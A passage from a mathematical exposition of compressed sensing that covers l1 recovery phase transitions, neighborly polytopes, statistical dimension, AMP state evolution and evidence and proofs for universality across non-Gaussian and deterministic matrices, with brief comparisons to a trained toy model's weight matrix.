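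For signed recovery with N = 1,000, m = 500 and k = 100, the leading terms in the sum have ℓ just above 500. About 10³⁸⁹ faces G of this size contain a given F. The internal angle is about 10⁻²²⁷ and the external angle about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, so the chance that F disappears is about 10⁻²⁵. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of k. All entries are powers of ten and include only the exponential rates, not the smaller corrections.

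| k | Number of faces | Chance that a face disappears | Expected number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58 | −151 | −93 |
| 45 | 93 | −92 | 1 |
| 100 | 171 | −25 | 146 |
| 150 | 229 | −4 | 224 |
| 192 | 270 | 0 | 270 |

The weak threshold is where the third column reaches zero, at k = 192, or ρ = 0.385. Below it, the chance of losing a given face shrinks exponentially with N, and so does the expected share of lost faces. The exponent cannot become positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Above the threshold, the most probable dimension of the cone's nearest face exceeds m, so the sum includes the bulk of the intrinsic volumes and the chance of losing a face is close to 1.

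The strong threshold comes from the last column. The expected number of lost faces is the product of the two preceding columns, and its exponent changes sign between k = 44 and k = 45, at ρ = 0.089. Below this point, the expected number tends to zero, so the probability that any face is lost does too.

Donoho uses the same sum for the intermediate requirement that, for most sets of positions, ℓ1 recovery work for every choice of signs. The chance of losing a face then has to be small compared with 1/2ᵏ, because each set of positions has 2ᵏ faces. At δ = 1/2 this gives ρ of about 0.19. With 1,000 entries and 500 measurements, recovery works for all signs and positions with up to 44 active entries, for all signs on most sets of positions with up to about 95, and for most signs and positions with up to 192.

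The argument is weaker above the strong threshold, where the expected number of lost faces grows without limit but a few unusually bad matrices could account for most of that number. Donoho therefore describes his strong curve as a lower bound on the true threshold, and only the weak curve as exact.

### Neighborly polytopes

Below the strong threshold, the projected polytope has a property called neighborliness, which geometers had studied long before compressed sensing. A polytope is k-neighborly if every set of k vertices spans a face. For a cross-polytope and its projections, the condition applies only to sets without a pair of opposite vertices, since a line between opposite vertices always passes through the centre. ℓ1 recovery works for every signed vector with k active entries exactly when the projected cross-polytope keeps all its vertices and is k-neighborly in this restricted sense.

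This property is hard to picture because in three dimensions only a tetrahedron has an edge between every two vertices. In high dimensions it is common. The columns of a Gaussian matrix are N random points in m dimensions. Donoho and Tanner recall that when m is fixed and N grows, the number of points on the outside of the cloud grows only like a power of log N, so nearly all points are inside. But with 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, every point is a vertex of the convex hull, every line between two points is an edge, and every set of up to about 133 points, the strong threshold for these dimensions, spans a face.

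Other matrices can do much better than Gaussian ones when the unknown vector has nonnegative entries. Let column i of A be (tᵢ, tᵢ², …, tᵢᵐ), with different positive numbers tᵢ. Then any k ≤ m/2 columns span a face. To prove this, let q(t) be the product of (t − tᵢ)² over the k active positions. Its degree is at most m, so q(0) − q(t) is a linear function of (t, t², …, tᵐ). This function equals q(0) at the active columns, where q is zero, and is smaller at all others, where q is positive. It is also smaller at the origin, where it is zero. The active columns therefore span a face that does not contain the origin, and ℓ1 recovery succeeds.

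With 100 measurements, such a matrix can recover every nonnegative vector with up to 50 active entries, however long the vector is. A Gaussian matrix guarantees recovery only up to 13 active entries for vectors with 200 entries, and fewer for longer ones. The Gaussian strong threshold for nonnegative vectors is therefore not geometrically optimal. However, many columns of the first matrix are nearly parallel, so small measurement errors would ruin the result.

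No choice of columns achieves this for signed vectors. Linial and Novik (2006) proved in *How neighborly can a centrally symmetric polytope be?* that k can be at most of order m/(1 + log(N/m)) for any polytope that is symmetric about its centre. Gaussian matrices already reach this order, so another matrix can improve on their strong threshold by at most a constant factor.

The weak threshold can exceed ρ = 1/2, even though a projected cross-polytope with N > m + 1 can be at most m/2-neighborly. Donoho calculates that the weak threshold passes 1/2 at δ of about 0.70 and rises to 1 as δ approaches 1. In the same limit, the strong threshold is only about 0.17. When δ is above about 0.70, some sets of slightly more than m/2 vertices still fail to span a face, but they are extremely rare for a random matrix.

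### The same boundary from the size of a cone

The second derivation concerns one sparse vector x at a time. The descent cone D of x contains the directions in which a small enough step from x does not increase the sum of absolute values. By the small-step argument given earlier, ℓ1 recovery succeeds exactly when the null space of A contains none of these directions except zero. This would be easy to check if D were a d-dimensional subspace, because two subspaces in general position in N dimensions share only the origin if their dimensions add up to at most N. The null space has N − m dimensions, so recovery would succeed whenever m was at least d.

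Amelunxen and colleagues show that nearly the same rule holds for cones if their dimension is defined in the right way. Each Gaussian point u in N dimensions has a nearest point in the cone. The cone's statistical dimension is the squared distance from the origin to that nearest point, averaged over all u. For a subspace, this is the ordinary dimension. For the set of all nonnegative vectors, it is N/2, because on average half the coordinates of u are negative and contribute nothing.

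The statistical dimension links the two derivations because it is also the mean of the intrinsic volumes, v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + …. The cone at a face of the cross-polytope is the descent cone of the vectors inside that face. Amelunxen and colleagues start from the same exact formula for the chance that a random subspace meets a cone, 2(v_{m+1} + v_{m+3} + …). They then prove that the intrinsic volumes of every cone concentrate around their mean, rather than estimating the angles. If m is well below the mean, the sum in brackets includes almost every second intrinsic volume of significant size. These add up to about 1/2, so the failure probability is close to 1. If m is well above the mean, the sum is close to 0, and so is the failure probability.

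In high dimensions, the squared length of the nearest point is almost always close to the statistical dimension, because the length changes little when u changes little. If the nearest point lies in a face of dimension j, its squared length is also close to j, because it is a sum of j squared normal variables. So j is nearly always close to the statistical dimension.

For a vertex of the octahedron, the statistical dimension is 0.392 + 2 × 0.333 + 3 × 0.108 = 1.38. The success rate is 33% at m = 1 and 78% at m = 2, so even in three dimensions, a straight line between the two rates crosses 50% close to the statistical dimension.

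### Calculating the statistical dimension

For larger problems, it is easier to measure the distance from u to the polar cone, which contains all directions at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every direction in D. This distance equals the length of the nearest point in D. The polar cone of the ℓ1 descent cone consists of vectors with the following entries, for some number z ≥ 0:

- z times the sign of xᵢ at each active position,
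- any number between −z and z at each inactive position.

For a fixed z, each active position contributes (uᵢ − z sign(xᵢ))² to the squared distance, which is 1 + z² on average. An inactive position contributes nothing if |uᵢ| is at most z and otherwise (|uᵢ| − z)². Its average is 2g(z), where g is the same function as in the formula for the recovery curve. If the entries of x cannot be negative, the polar cone allows any number up to z at the inactive positions, so only values of uᵢ above z contribute, and the average is g(z). With κ = 1 for nonnegative vectors and κ = 2 for signed ones, the statistical dimension is approximately

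the minimum over z ≥ 0 of k(1 + z²) + κ(N − k) g(z).

Strictly, this formula gives an upper bound, because it uses the same z for every u, while the nearest point of the polar cone can have a different z for each u. For signed vectors, Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the bound is too high by at most 2√(N/k). With 50 active entries out of 10,000, the error is at most about 28 of the 355 measurements. With 5,000 out of a million, the error limit is the same, but the formula gives about 35,500 measurements. The approximation is poor only for very small problems. For a vertex of the octahedron, it gives 2.05 when the correct value is 1.38.

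To obtain the recovery curve, set the expression equal to m and divide by m:

1 = ρ(1 + z²) + κ(1/δ − ρ) g(z).

Solving for ρ gives the same fraction that Donoho, Maleki and Montanari found from their algorithm. Because any z is allowed, the largest ρ for which m measurements are enough is the maximum of this fraction over z, as in their formula.

Written as a statistical dimension, the formula divides the measurements between active and inactive entries. For nonnegative vectors with N = 400 and m = 100, the best z is about 0.94, so each active entry uses 1.88 dimensions and each inactive entry uses 0.086. At the threshold of 36.5 active entries, the active entries account for 69 of the 100 measurements and the 363.5 inactive entries for the other 31. A larger z would increase the dimensions used by each active entry and decrease those used by each inactive entry.

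The same reasoning also explains the approximation m ≈ 2k log(N/m) for very sparse vectors. When there are many more inactive entries than active ones, z must be large enough to make g(z) tiny. Since g(z) falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), z² must be about 2 log(N/m). The inactive entries then contribute little in total, and each of the k active entries contributes about z², or 2 log(N/m).

For vectors confined to a box, each of the k entries strictly between the bounds can move in both directions and contributes 1 to the statistical dimension. Each of the other N − k entries can move only inwards and contributes 1/2. The statistical dimension is therefore k + (N − k)/2, and setting it equal to m gives the known threshold, k = 2m − N. The intrinsic volumes here are coin-tossing probabilities, because the random number for each of the N − k entries at a bound is equally likely to have the right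 or the wrong sign.

### What the two derivations can and cannot do

The cone argument gives the weak threshold much more easily, but it works poorly for the strong one. A guarantee for all vectors requires the failure probability of each face to be smaller than one divided by the number of faces, so it depends on extremely rare events. The concentration bound of Amelunxen and colleagues covers such events but overstates their probability. With 1,000 signed entries and 500 measurements, adding up their bound over all faces guarantees the recovery of every vector with up to about 7 active entries, while the angle sum guarantees it for up to 44.

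The cone argument works for any convex objective, whereas the angle sum needs a polytope whose angles can be calculated. For example, the cone argument applies to recovering a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements by minimising the sum of its singular values. The matrices whose singular values add up to at most 1 form a rounded body, so there is no finite list of faces to count. But the descent cone still has a statistical dimension, and in experiments with 30×30 matrices, Amelunxen and colleagues found that this dimension predicted the line of 50% success almost perfectly.

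They also study how to separate a sum of two vectors, one sparse in the usual coordinates and the other sparse in randomly rotated coordinates. If the sum of absolute values of the second vector is known, convex optimisation can separate them when the statistical dimensions of their descent cones add up to less than N and fails when they add up to more, again apart from a margin of order √N. Experiments with N = 100 also agreed with this prediction.

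Earlier cone arguments, beginning with work by Rudelson and Vershynin, used an inequality for Gaussian processes. The inequality shows that recovery succeeds when m is large enough, but does not by itself show that recovery fails below that point. The exact formula for intersecting cones shows both, which establishes that the boundary is a real transition.

Only part of this theory applies to a particular matrix, such as the trained W of a toy model. ℓ1 recovery still succeeds for the faces that survive and only for those, and one can check each face individually. But the predicted share of surviving faces assumes that the null space is equally likely to point in any direction. This holds exactly for Gaussian matrices but not for matrices whose entries are random signs, +1 or −1, so neither derivation implies that their boundary lies on the same curve.

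## Does the boundary move when the matrix is not Gaussian?

At small sizes, the distribution of the matrix entries can greatly affect recovery. A 2×3 Gaussian matrix recovers, on average, 78% of signed vectors with one active entry. If the entries are random signs, +1 or −1, the average falls to 25%. Each column then lies on one of only two lines, so at least two of the three columns are parallel, and ℓ1 recovery cannot distinguish parallel columns. A quarter of the time all three are parallel and recovery always fails. Otherwise it succeeds only when the active entry corresponds to the column that isn't parallel to the others, which is a third of the vectors.

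Parallel columns quickly become rare as the matrix grows. A 20×200 matrix of random signs has on average 0.04 parallel pairs. But its null space is still not equally likely to point in every direction, so the Gaussian derivations do not apply. In 2009 no other theorem predicted the boundary for such matrices, so Donoho and Tanner looked for it by experiment.

### Nearly three million recovery problems

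They compared Gaussian matrices with eight other kinds.

| Matrix | Construction |
|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Independent entries, 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| Rademacher | Independent entries, +1 or −1 with equal probability |
| Ternary (three versions) | Independent entries −1, 0 or 1, of which one third, three fifths or nine tenths are zero on average |
| Fourier | m random rows of the N×N discrete cosine transform |
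| Hadamard | m random rows of an N×N matrix of signs whose rows are perpendicular |
| Expander | Ones in a fixed fifteenth of the positions in each column, zeros elsewhere, and no two columns the same |

The Fourier and Hadamard matrices are much less random than the others, since chance decides only which rows to keep.

For most of these matrices, Donoho and Tanner used N = 200, 400 and 1,600. Their Hadamard data covered only N = 256 and 512. At N = 1,600 they took nine values of m, from 160 to 1,440, and for each m they varied k so that the success rate ran from about 95% down to 5%. As before, a success meant matching the true vector to six digits. The active positions were random, with values uniform on [0, 1] for nonnegative vectors and on [−1, 1] for signed ones. For each combination of N, m and k, they ran 200 random problems with each type of non-Gaussian matrix and 1,000 with the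 Gaussian baseline. In total they solved 2,948,000 linear programmes, which took 6.8 years of processor time.

They found the 50% point for each m by joining the measured success rates with straight lines and reading off the value of k/m where the line crossed one half. They plotted these points for N = 1,600, or N = 512 for the Hadamard matrices. To the naked eye, the points for all nine kinds of matrix followed the nonnegative curve for nonnegative vectors and the signed curve for signed vectors.

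### A statistical comparison with the Gaussian matrices

A plot can hide small differences, so Donoho and Tanner also compared success rates at each combination of N, m and k. They calculated

Z = (Gaussian success rate − other success rate) / standard error of the difference.

If the two true probabilities are equal, Z is approximately standard normal and lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Near a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points. At N = 1,600 and m = 800, the signed threshold is about 308 active entries, and a shift of 2.5 entries would give a Z of about 2. The test can therefore detect threshold shifts of less than 1%.

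They first tried the method on cases with a known answer. When they compared Gaussian matrices with a fresh batch of Gaussian matrices, 345 of 361 Z-scores (95.6%) lay within ±2. When they compared nonnegative recovery with signed recovery, the scores were far from normal.

For the non-Gaussian matrices, the great majority of scores also lay within ±2, but the average scores were not zero and drifted steadily with δ. Donoho and Tanner therefore rejected exact agreement at finite size. For the Bernoulli and Fourier matrices and the two denser ternary ones, a straight line in δ described the drift well, with a height and slope proportional to 1/√N. The next table gives the differences in success rate that their fitted lines imply at N = 200, in percentage points, near 50% success. A positive number means the matrix did better than a Gaussian one.

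| Matrix | Nonnegative, δ = 0.1 | Nonnegative, δ = 0.9 | Signed, δ = 0.1 | Signed, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | +3.3 | −3.8 | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| Fourier | +7.3 | −8.2 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| Ternary, one third zeros | +2.0 | −0.7 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| Ternary, three fifths zeros | +1.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

At N = 1,600 the fitted differences are 2.8 times smaller, so the largest is about 3 points. The transition also narrows as 1/√N, so the difference amounts to a roughly constant number of active entries. If the nonnegative transition is as wide as the signed one, the 50% point for Fourier matrices and nonnegative vectors at δ = 0.9 is about 1.7 entries below the Gaussian one at both sizes. The threshold for this δ is about 1,300 entries at N = 1,600.

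The difference shrinks over the three sizes but might still level off above zero, so Donoho and Tanner added 16 terms that did not depend on N to the fit. These terms did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.75). Of the powers of N they tried, 1/√N fit best. The evidence covers only an eightfold range of N, but any permanent difference for these matrices would have to be very small.

### Matrices that fell below the curve

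At N = 200, the ternary matrices with 90% zeros and the expander matrices fitted much worse. Some Z-scores reached 20, and when m was small, the success rate fell to 50% at clearly fewer active entries than with Gaussian matrices. The table gives the number of active entries at which the success rate was closest to 50%, first for nonnegative and then for signed vectors.

| N | m | Gaussian | Ternary, 90% zeros | Expander |
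|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| 200 | 40 | 13 / 10 | 11 / 8 | 9 / 8 |
| 200 | 60 | 25 / 18 | 23 / 16 | 22 / 18 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 39 / 30 | 38 / 29 | 40 / 31 |

Donoho and Tanner trace the shift to small sets of linearly dependent columns. The simplest case is a column of zeros, which leaves no information about the corresponding vector entry in the measurements. Each ternary entry is zero with probability 0.9, so a column of 20 is all zeros with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and a 20×200 matrix has about 24 such columns. A random vector with five active entries avoids all of them only about half the time, so zero columns alone would lower the success rate to around 50% at k = 5, the same sparsity at which a Gaussian matrix reaches that rate for nonnegative vectors. With 160 rows, the chance that any of 1,600 columns is zero is less than one in 10,000. In a toy model,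 zero columns do not disappear as the matrix grows, because training produces one whenever it drops a feature.

The dependent sets are larger in the expander matrices. At N = 200 with up to 40 rows, Donoho and Tanner found sets of only six dependent columns. At N = 1,600 and m = 160, they found none with fewer than 161 columns, the size at which every set is dependent in a matrix with 160 rows.

The statistical evidence for universality is weaker for these sparse matrices than for the others. Even a more flexible fit left a lot of structure unexplained at N = 200, and one term that did not shrink with N was significant for expanders with nonnegative vectors at small δ (p = 0.001). Donoho and Tanner attribute this result to the imperfect fit. The direct comparison at N = 1,600 supports their explanation, since the 50% points there are within one entry of the Gaussian values.

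The Rademacher and Hadamard results arrived after the rest of the analysis was finished, so they served as an independent test. Rademacher matrices behaved like the well-fitting group. They did slightly better than Gaussian matrices at N = 200, and the difference faded as N grew. For nonnegative vectors at N = 1,600, after allowing for the fitted drift, 380 of 394 Z-scores lay within ±2, compared with the 374 expected under a normal distribution. Hadamard matrices behaved like the sparse group, with a 50% point well below the Gaussian one at N = 256 and small δ. Most of this shift had disappeared by N = 512, but the scores for nonnegative vectors were still more spread out than a normal distribution predicts. Without tests on larger matrices, the Hadamard result is less certain than the Rademacher one.

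### The universality conjecture

From these results, Donoho and Tanner proposed that the phase transition is universal, meaning that if A comes from a "well-behaved" distribution and x is a random k-sparse vector, the success probability of ℓ1 recovery approaches that for a Gaussian matrix as N grows. Signed and nonnegative vectors have separate curves, and under this proposal neither curve moves when the distribution of the matrix changes. In statistical physics, universality usually means only that different systems behave alike near their transitions, which can occur at different places.

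Donoho and Tanner did not define "well-behaved", and their list of open problems includes finding out which matrices qualify. A matrix whose entries are all 1 clearly does not, because its columns are identical and it recovers almost nothing. Neither does the matrix with columns (t, t², …, tᵐ), which does notably better than a Gaussian one on nonnegative vectors. Donoho and Tanner noted that the matrices in their experiments were all close to orthogonal or had weakly dependent entries. They compared the problem to the central limit theorem, whose exact conditions mathematicians found only two centuries after the theorem first appeared.

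The conjecture covers only the weak threshold. The experiments could not have tested the strong one, because 200 random problems will almost never include a failure that affects one vector in a million. A matrix can also recover most vectors with dozens of active entries and still have no strong guarantee. For example, a ternary matrix with a column of zeros fails for a vector whose only active entry is in that column.

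Agreement in the limit also does not imply agreement at practical sizes. In *Sparsity/Undersampling Tradeoffs in Anisotropic Undersampling, with Applications in MR Imaging/Spectroscopy*, Monajemi and Donoho (2017) point out that MRI scanners record Fourier coefficients in whole lines, so the only way to save time is to skip entire lines. The Fourier experiments that matched the Gaussian curve skipped individual coefficients at random. In simulations on 24×24 and 48×48 grids, sampling random coefficients again gave a transition close to the Gaussian curve, while sampling random lines gave one substantially below it.

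This happens because complete lines split the recovery of an s×s image into s separate problems with s unknowns each, and the image is recovered only if all of them succeed. With s = 24, a 50% chance of recovering the image requires a success rate of about 97% on each column, which is reached only well below the threshold. Monajemi and Donoho find that the gap closes as the image grows, but only at sizes too large to be practical. The transition for each column has a width proportional to 1/√s, and the image has N = s² pixels, so by a rough estimate, halving the gap takes about sixteen times as many pixels.

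### Fixed matrices and random vectors

The 2009 experiments drew a new random matrix for each problem. Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues (2013), in *Deterministic matrices matching the compressed sensing phase transitions of Gaussian random matrices*, removed this source of randomness. They tested six families of matrices that follow fixed recipes:

- Spikes and Sines, which puts the identity matrix next to a Fourier matrix, so that N = 2m.
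- Spikes and Noiselets, which replaces the sinusoids with noise-like patterns.
- Chirp matrices, whose columns are waves with steadily rising frequency.
- Paley frames, which use the pattern of square numbers modulo a prime.
- Delsarte–Goethals frames, whose columns come from the words of an error-correcting code.
- Grassmannian frames, whose columns are spread out so that the largest overlap between any two is as small as possible.

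Only the sparse vector was random. Its entries were between 0 and 1, nonnegative, real or complex, and each of these four cases has its own Gaussian curve. For every family of matrices, Monajemi and colleagues found that ℓ1 recovery of typical sparse vectors succeeded in the same region as for Gaussian matrices.

This is harder to explain than the 2009 result. A fixed matrix has a single null space, so the probability that a random subspace meets a cone does not directly apply to it. For signed and nonnegative vectors, the finding means that these particular projections keep nearly the same fraction of faces as a typical random projection. The toy model is similar, because W is fixed after training and only the input varies. However, the six families were all designed to have columns that overlap little, while W is trained to reduce a loss.

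*Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices that Satisfy a Statistical Isometry Property* (2009) had already given some reason to expect fixed matrices to work for most vectors. It gives simple conditions under which a fixed matrix nearly preserves the length of the overwhelming majority of k-sparse vectors, and chirp and Delsarte–Goethals matrices meet them. But nearly preserving lengths does not determine the exact position of a threshold, so this result does not show that the threshold matches the Gaussian one.

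The strong threshold of a fixed matrix can be much worse than the Gaussian one. *Derandomized compressed sensing* (2019) notes that some matrices with the smallest possible overlap between columns have a linearly dependent set of only on the order of √m columns. No method can recover every vector whose active entries include that set, but ℓ1 recovery works for random vectors with many more active entries.

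Spikes and Sines with m = 10,000 and N = 20,000 is an example. The Fourier transform of 100 equally spaced spikes is another set of 100 equally spaced spikes, so a vector with 100 active spikes has the same measurements as one with 100 active sinusoids. With suitable scaling, the two vectors also have the same sum of absolute values. ℓ1 recovery therefore fails for some vectors with 100 active entries, while with a Gaussian matrix of the same shape it succeeds for every signed vector with up to about 890.

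This problem almost never affects random vectors. The signed weak threshold for a Gaussian matrix of this shape is about 3,850 active entries. At that sparsity, a random vector has on average about 39 active entries among the 200 positions involved. This dependence can cause a failure only if at least 100 of those positions are active, which happens for fewer than one vector in 10²⁰.

Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Reed Muller Sensing Matrices and the LASSO*, reported that Delsarte–Goethals frames outperformed Gaussian matrices, with and without noise, which seems to conflict with the match. The LASSO is not quite the same method as ℓ1 recovery with exact constraints, because it minimises the sum of absolute values plus a penalty for misfit instead of requiring an exact fit to the measurements. A modest advantage at finite size would also be compatible with a shared limit, as it was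 for the Rademacher matrices at N = 200.

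## How much of the universality has been proved, and where does it break?

The first proof of universality came from approximate message passing (AMP), the iterative algorithm that also produced the short formula for the recovery curve. AMP computes its estimate by repeatedly multiplying by A, so one can track how each matrix entry affects the result. This is much harder for ℓ1 recovery, whose answer is defined only as the solution of an optimisation problem.

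### The algorithm and its correction term

Scale the matrix so that its entries have variance 1/m, which gives each column a length of about one. AMP starts with the estimate x⁰ = 0 and the residual r⁰ = y, and repeats three steps:

uᵗ = xᵗ + Aᵀrᵗ

xᵗ⁺¹ = η(uᵗ)

rᵗ⁺¹ = y − Axᵗ⁺¹ + (kₜ₊₁/m) rᵗ

The function η moves every entry towards zero by a fixed cut-off and sets entries smaller than the cut-off to zero. For nonnegative vectors, it also sets negative entries to zero. The new estimate has kₜ₊₁ nonzero entries.

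The first iteration is a one-step decoder, much like the toy model's. Entry i of u⁰ = AᵀAx is roughly xᵢ plus interference from the other active entries, the sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)xⱼ, where aᵢ is column i of A. The overlaps between columns have mean zero and variance 1/m, so the interference behaves like Gaussian noise whose variance is the sum of the squared entries of x, divided by m. If 30 of 400 entries equal 1 and m = 100, the variance is 0.3, and the noise is about half as large as an active entry. The cut-off removes the noise at most inactive positions. The remaining error is smaller than x, so it causes less interference in the next iteration.

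From the second iteration on, the estimate depends on A, and its errors are correlated with the overlaps. The last term in the residual corrects for this. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari, 2012) explains the correction with a simpler example. Let B be a symmetric N×N matrix with zeros on the diagonal and otherwise independent entries of variance 1/N, and multiply the all-ones vector by B twice. The first entry of the result is the sum of B₁ᵢBᵢⱼ over all i and j. The terms with j ≠ 1 add up to roughly a standard normal variable, but the terms with j = 1 are squares and add up to about 1, so the result has mean 1 instead of 0. Subtracting the original vector removes this bias. The correction term in AMP likewise cancels the part of an entry's influence on other entries that immediately comes back to it.

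In simulations with N = 1,000, Donoho and colleagues found that AMP succeeded up to the theoretical curve, while the same thresholding without the correction failed at substantially lower sparsity ratios.

### How the recovery curve comes out

With the correction, uᵗ behaves like x plus normal noise of variance σₜ², and this variance follows a recursion called state evolution:

σₜ₊₁² = (1/δ) · E[(η(X + σₜG) − X)²].

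Here X is a random entry of x, G is a standard normal variable, and the cut-off in η is zσₜ. The factor 1/δ = N/m arises because all N entries contribute errors to the interference and each squared overlap averages 1/m.

Exact recovery corresponds to the fixed point σ = 0. When σₜ is small, an active entry lies far above the cut-off, so its error is σₜ(G − z), with mean square σₜ²(1 + z²). An inactive entry contributes κg(z)σₜ², with the same g and κ as in the formula for the curve. Each iteration therefore multiplies the variance by

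[k(1 + z²) + κ(N − k)g(z)] / m.

Minimising the numerator over z gives the formula for the statistical dimension of the descent cone. With the best z, small noise therefore shrinks if m exceeds the statistical dimension and grows otherwise. The same condition defines the recovery curve. Larger noise is never multiplied by a bigger factor, because the thresholding error on an active entry, relative to the noise, is greatest when the entry is large compared with the noise. Below the curve, the variance therefore falls to zero from any starting point.

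In the example with N = 400, m = 100 and 30 active entries equal to 1, the first iteration reduces the variance from 0.30 to about 0.22. The factor by which each iteration multiplies the variance then approaches 0.88, at which rate a tenfold reduction takes about 18 iterations. With 45 active entries, above the threshold of 36.5, the factor for small noise is about 1.14 even at the best cut-off, so the error cannot vanish.

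Donoho and colleagues express the boundary in terms of denoising. Suppose we observe every entry of x with added normal noise of variance 1, and a fraction k/N of the entries are active. We estimate x by thresholding, with the cut-off that minimizes the worst-case mean squared error per entry. AMP succeeds when δ is larger than this minimized error and fails when δ is smaller. The same rule predicts the transition for other structures, such as signals whose active entries come in groups, if a denoiser suited to that structure replaces thresholding.

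State evolution is exact only in the limit of large N, but it is accurate at moderate sizes. Donoho and colleagues simulated the recovery of a signal with 5,000 entries, 4.5% of them equal to 1, from 1,500 measurements. The predicted and simulated errors were hard to tell apart at every iteration.

### From Gaussian to other independent entries

Bayati and colleagues proved that state evolution does not depend on the distribution of the matrix entries, as long as the entries are independent, have mean zero and the same variance, and are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's.

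If η is a polynomial, every entry of the estimate is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and so is any power of it. In the expected value, terms in which some matrix entry appears only once vanish because that entry has mean zero. Terms in which an entry appears three or more times involve fewer different entries, so there are too few of them to matter. The remaining terms, in which every entry appears exactly twice, depend only on the variance. For two distributions with the same variance, the moments of the estimate therefore differ by at most a constant times 1/√N after any fixed number of iterations. The actual thresholding function is not a polynomial, so the proof approximates it by polynomials.

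This result concerns AMP, and two further arguments connect it to ℓ1 recovery. Above the curve, Bayati and colleagues run AMP until it settles at a positive noise level. With a suitable cut-off, its estimate nearly fits the measurements and has a sum of absolute values clearly smaller than that of x. A small adjustment makes the fit exact while keeping the sum smaller, so ℓ1 recovery does not return x.

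Below the curve, the proof requires a certificate that x is the best solution. The certificate is a vector v = Aᵀw that equals the sign of xᵢ at each active position and lies strictly between −1 and 1 elsewhere. It represents the linear function from the polytope argument that reaches its maximum on the surviving face. AMP provides an approximate certificate because, when the iteration has nearly converged, Aᵀrᵗ is close to plus or minus the cut-off at the active positions and stays between these values at most others. An approximate certificate is enough if the columns on which |vᵢ| is close to 1 are far from linearly dependent.

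To prove this independence, Bayati and colleagues assume that each matrix entry includes a small independent Gaussian part. A matrix of random signs plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001 qualifies, but a matrix of random signs alone does not. They regard the assumption as an artefact of the proof. They do not need it to show that ℓ1 recovery fails above the curve, so that result also holds for random signs, but they do not prove that recovery succeeds below the curve for such matrices. The theorem also covers only signed vectors.

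### Replacing the entries one at a time

*Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications* (Oymak and Tropp, 2015) closed both gaps. It covers matrices with independent, symmetrically distributed entries that have mean zero and variance one. For some p above 4, the average of |Aᵢⱼ|ᵖ must also stay below a fixed bound. The entries can have different distributions. These conditions allow random signs, sparse matrices with a fixed share of nonzeros, and Student's t variables with five degrees of freedom, whose tails are much heavier than sub-Gaussian ones.

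The theorem applies to any closed convex cone whose statistical dimension is at least a fixed fraction of N. If m exceeds the statistical dimension by a fixed percentage, the null space of A avoids the cone, and if m falls short by a fixed percentage, the null space meets the cone. Each statement holds with probability at least 1 − C·N^(1−p/4), where C depends only on p. Since the theorem is about cones, it covers signed and nonnegative ℓ1 recovery as well as low-rank matrix recovery.

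Recovery succeeds if the minimum length of Ad, over all unit vectors d in the descent cone, is positive. To prove that it is, Oymak and Tropp replace the entries of A with Gaussian ones and bound the change in a smoothed version of the minimum. Each replacement preserves the entry's mean and variance, so only small higher-order terms contribute to the change. Lindeberg used the same method for the central limit theorem.

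Some directions d in the cone put most of their weight on a few coordinates, so replacing an entry in one of the corresponding columns of A can change Ad a lot. Oymak and Tropp group the directions by the small set of coordinates on which they may be large, and for each such set they replace only the other columns. They then show that the columns they did not replace have a negligible effect. To prove that recovery fails, they apply the same method to a dual condition. The null space must meet the cone if every vector Aᵀw, with w of length one, is a positive distance from the polar cone.

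The theorem proves the conjecture for the random-sign and ternary matrices in Donoho and Tanner's experiments. It does not cover their 0/1 matrices or expanders, whose entries have a positive mean, or their Fourier and Hadamard matrices, whose entries depend on each other.

Even for independent entries, the theorem has several limits. It shows that the transition window is small compared with N, whereas for Gaussian matrices the width is known to be of order √N. It gives no practical estimate of how large N must be, so the poor results of very sparse ternary matrices at N = 200 do not contradict it. It does not cover the case where k is a vanishing share of N, although Oymak and Tropp say that a refined argument reaches k proportional to N raised to a power slightly below 1. It also cannot establish the strong threshold for heavy-tailed entries, because a failure probability that falls only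 as a power of N cannot offset the exponentially large number of faces.

They also warn that some quantities are not universal. One is the greatest length of Ad when the entries of d are nonnegative and add up to 1. Length is convex, so a maximum occurs when one entry of d is 1 and the rest are 0, which makes it the length of A's longest column. Columns of random signs all have the same length, but heavy-tailed entries make some columns much longer than the rest.

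### Matrices with very little randomness

Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022), in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, treat matrices of the form A = JS, where J is fixed and S multiplies each column of J by a random sign. They place two such matrices in the same class if JᵀJ has the same limiting distribution of eigenvalues for both, and if every power of JᵀJ has nearly equal diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries of order at most about 1/√N. Spikes and Sines meets these conditions, and so do randomly chosen rows of a discrete cosine transform.

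Proximal gradient descent, a close relative of AMP without the correction term, provably behaves identically in the limit for all matrices in the same class, for any fixed number of steps. The proof also covers the error of the final estimate, but only if the penalty on x is strongly convex or the eigenvalues of JᵀJ stay above some positive number. Plain ℓ1 recovery with fewer measurements than unknowns meets neither condition, because the absolute value is straight on each side of zero and JᵀJ has zero eigenvalues. Adding a small multiple of the squared entries, known as the elastic net, makes the penalty strongly convex. In a noisy simulation with about two million entries and a very small squared term, Spikes and Sines, random cosine rows and uniformly random rotations gave indistinguishable errors.

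The theorem thus comes close to explaining the experiments with fixed matrices, though it does not prove that their ℓ1 threshold is on the Gaussian curve. The equiangular frames in those experiments also had complex entries, but the class is defined for real matrices.

Flipping the sign of a column has the same effect as flipping the sign of the corresponding entry of x, so the random signs in S make no difference if the signs of x are already random. They do change the problem when x is nonnegative. The toy model applies a fixed matrix to nonnegative inputs, so the theorem would not cover it even if W met the other conditions.

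The dependence on eigenvalues also disappears when the measurements are exact. ℓ1 recovery then depends only on the null space of A, so one can first replace A by a matrix with perpendicular rows of length one and the same null space. For this matrix, JᵀJ is the projection onto the row space of A,

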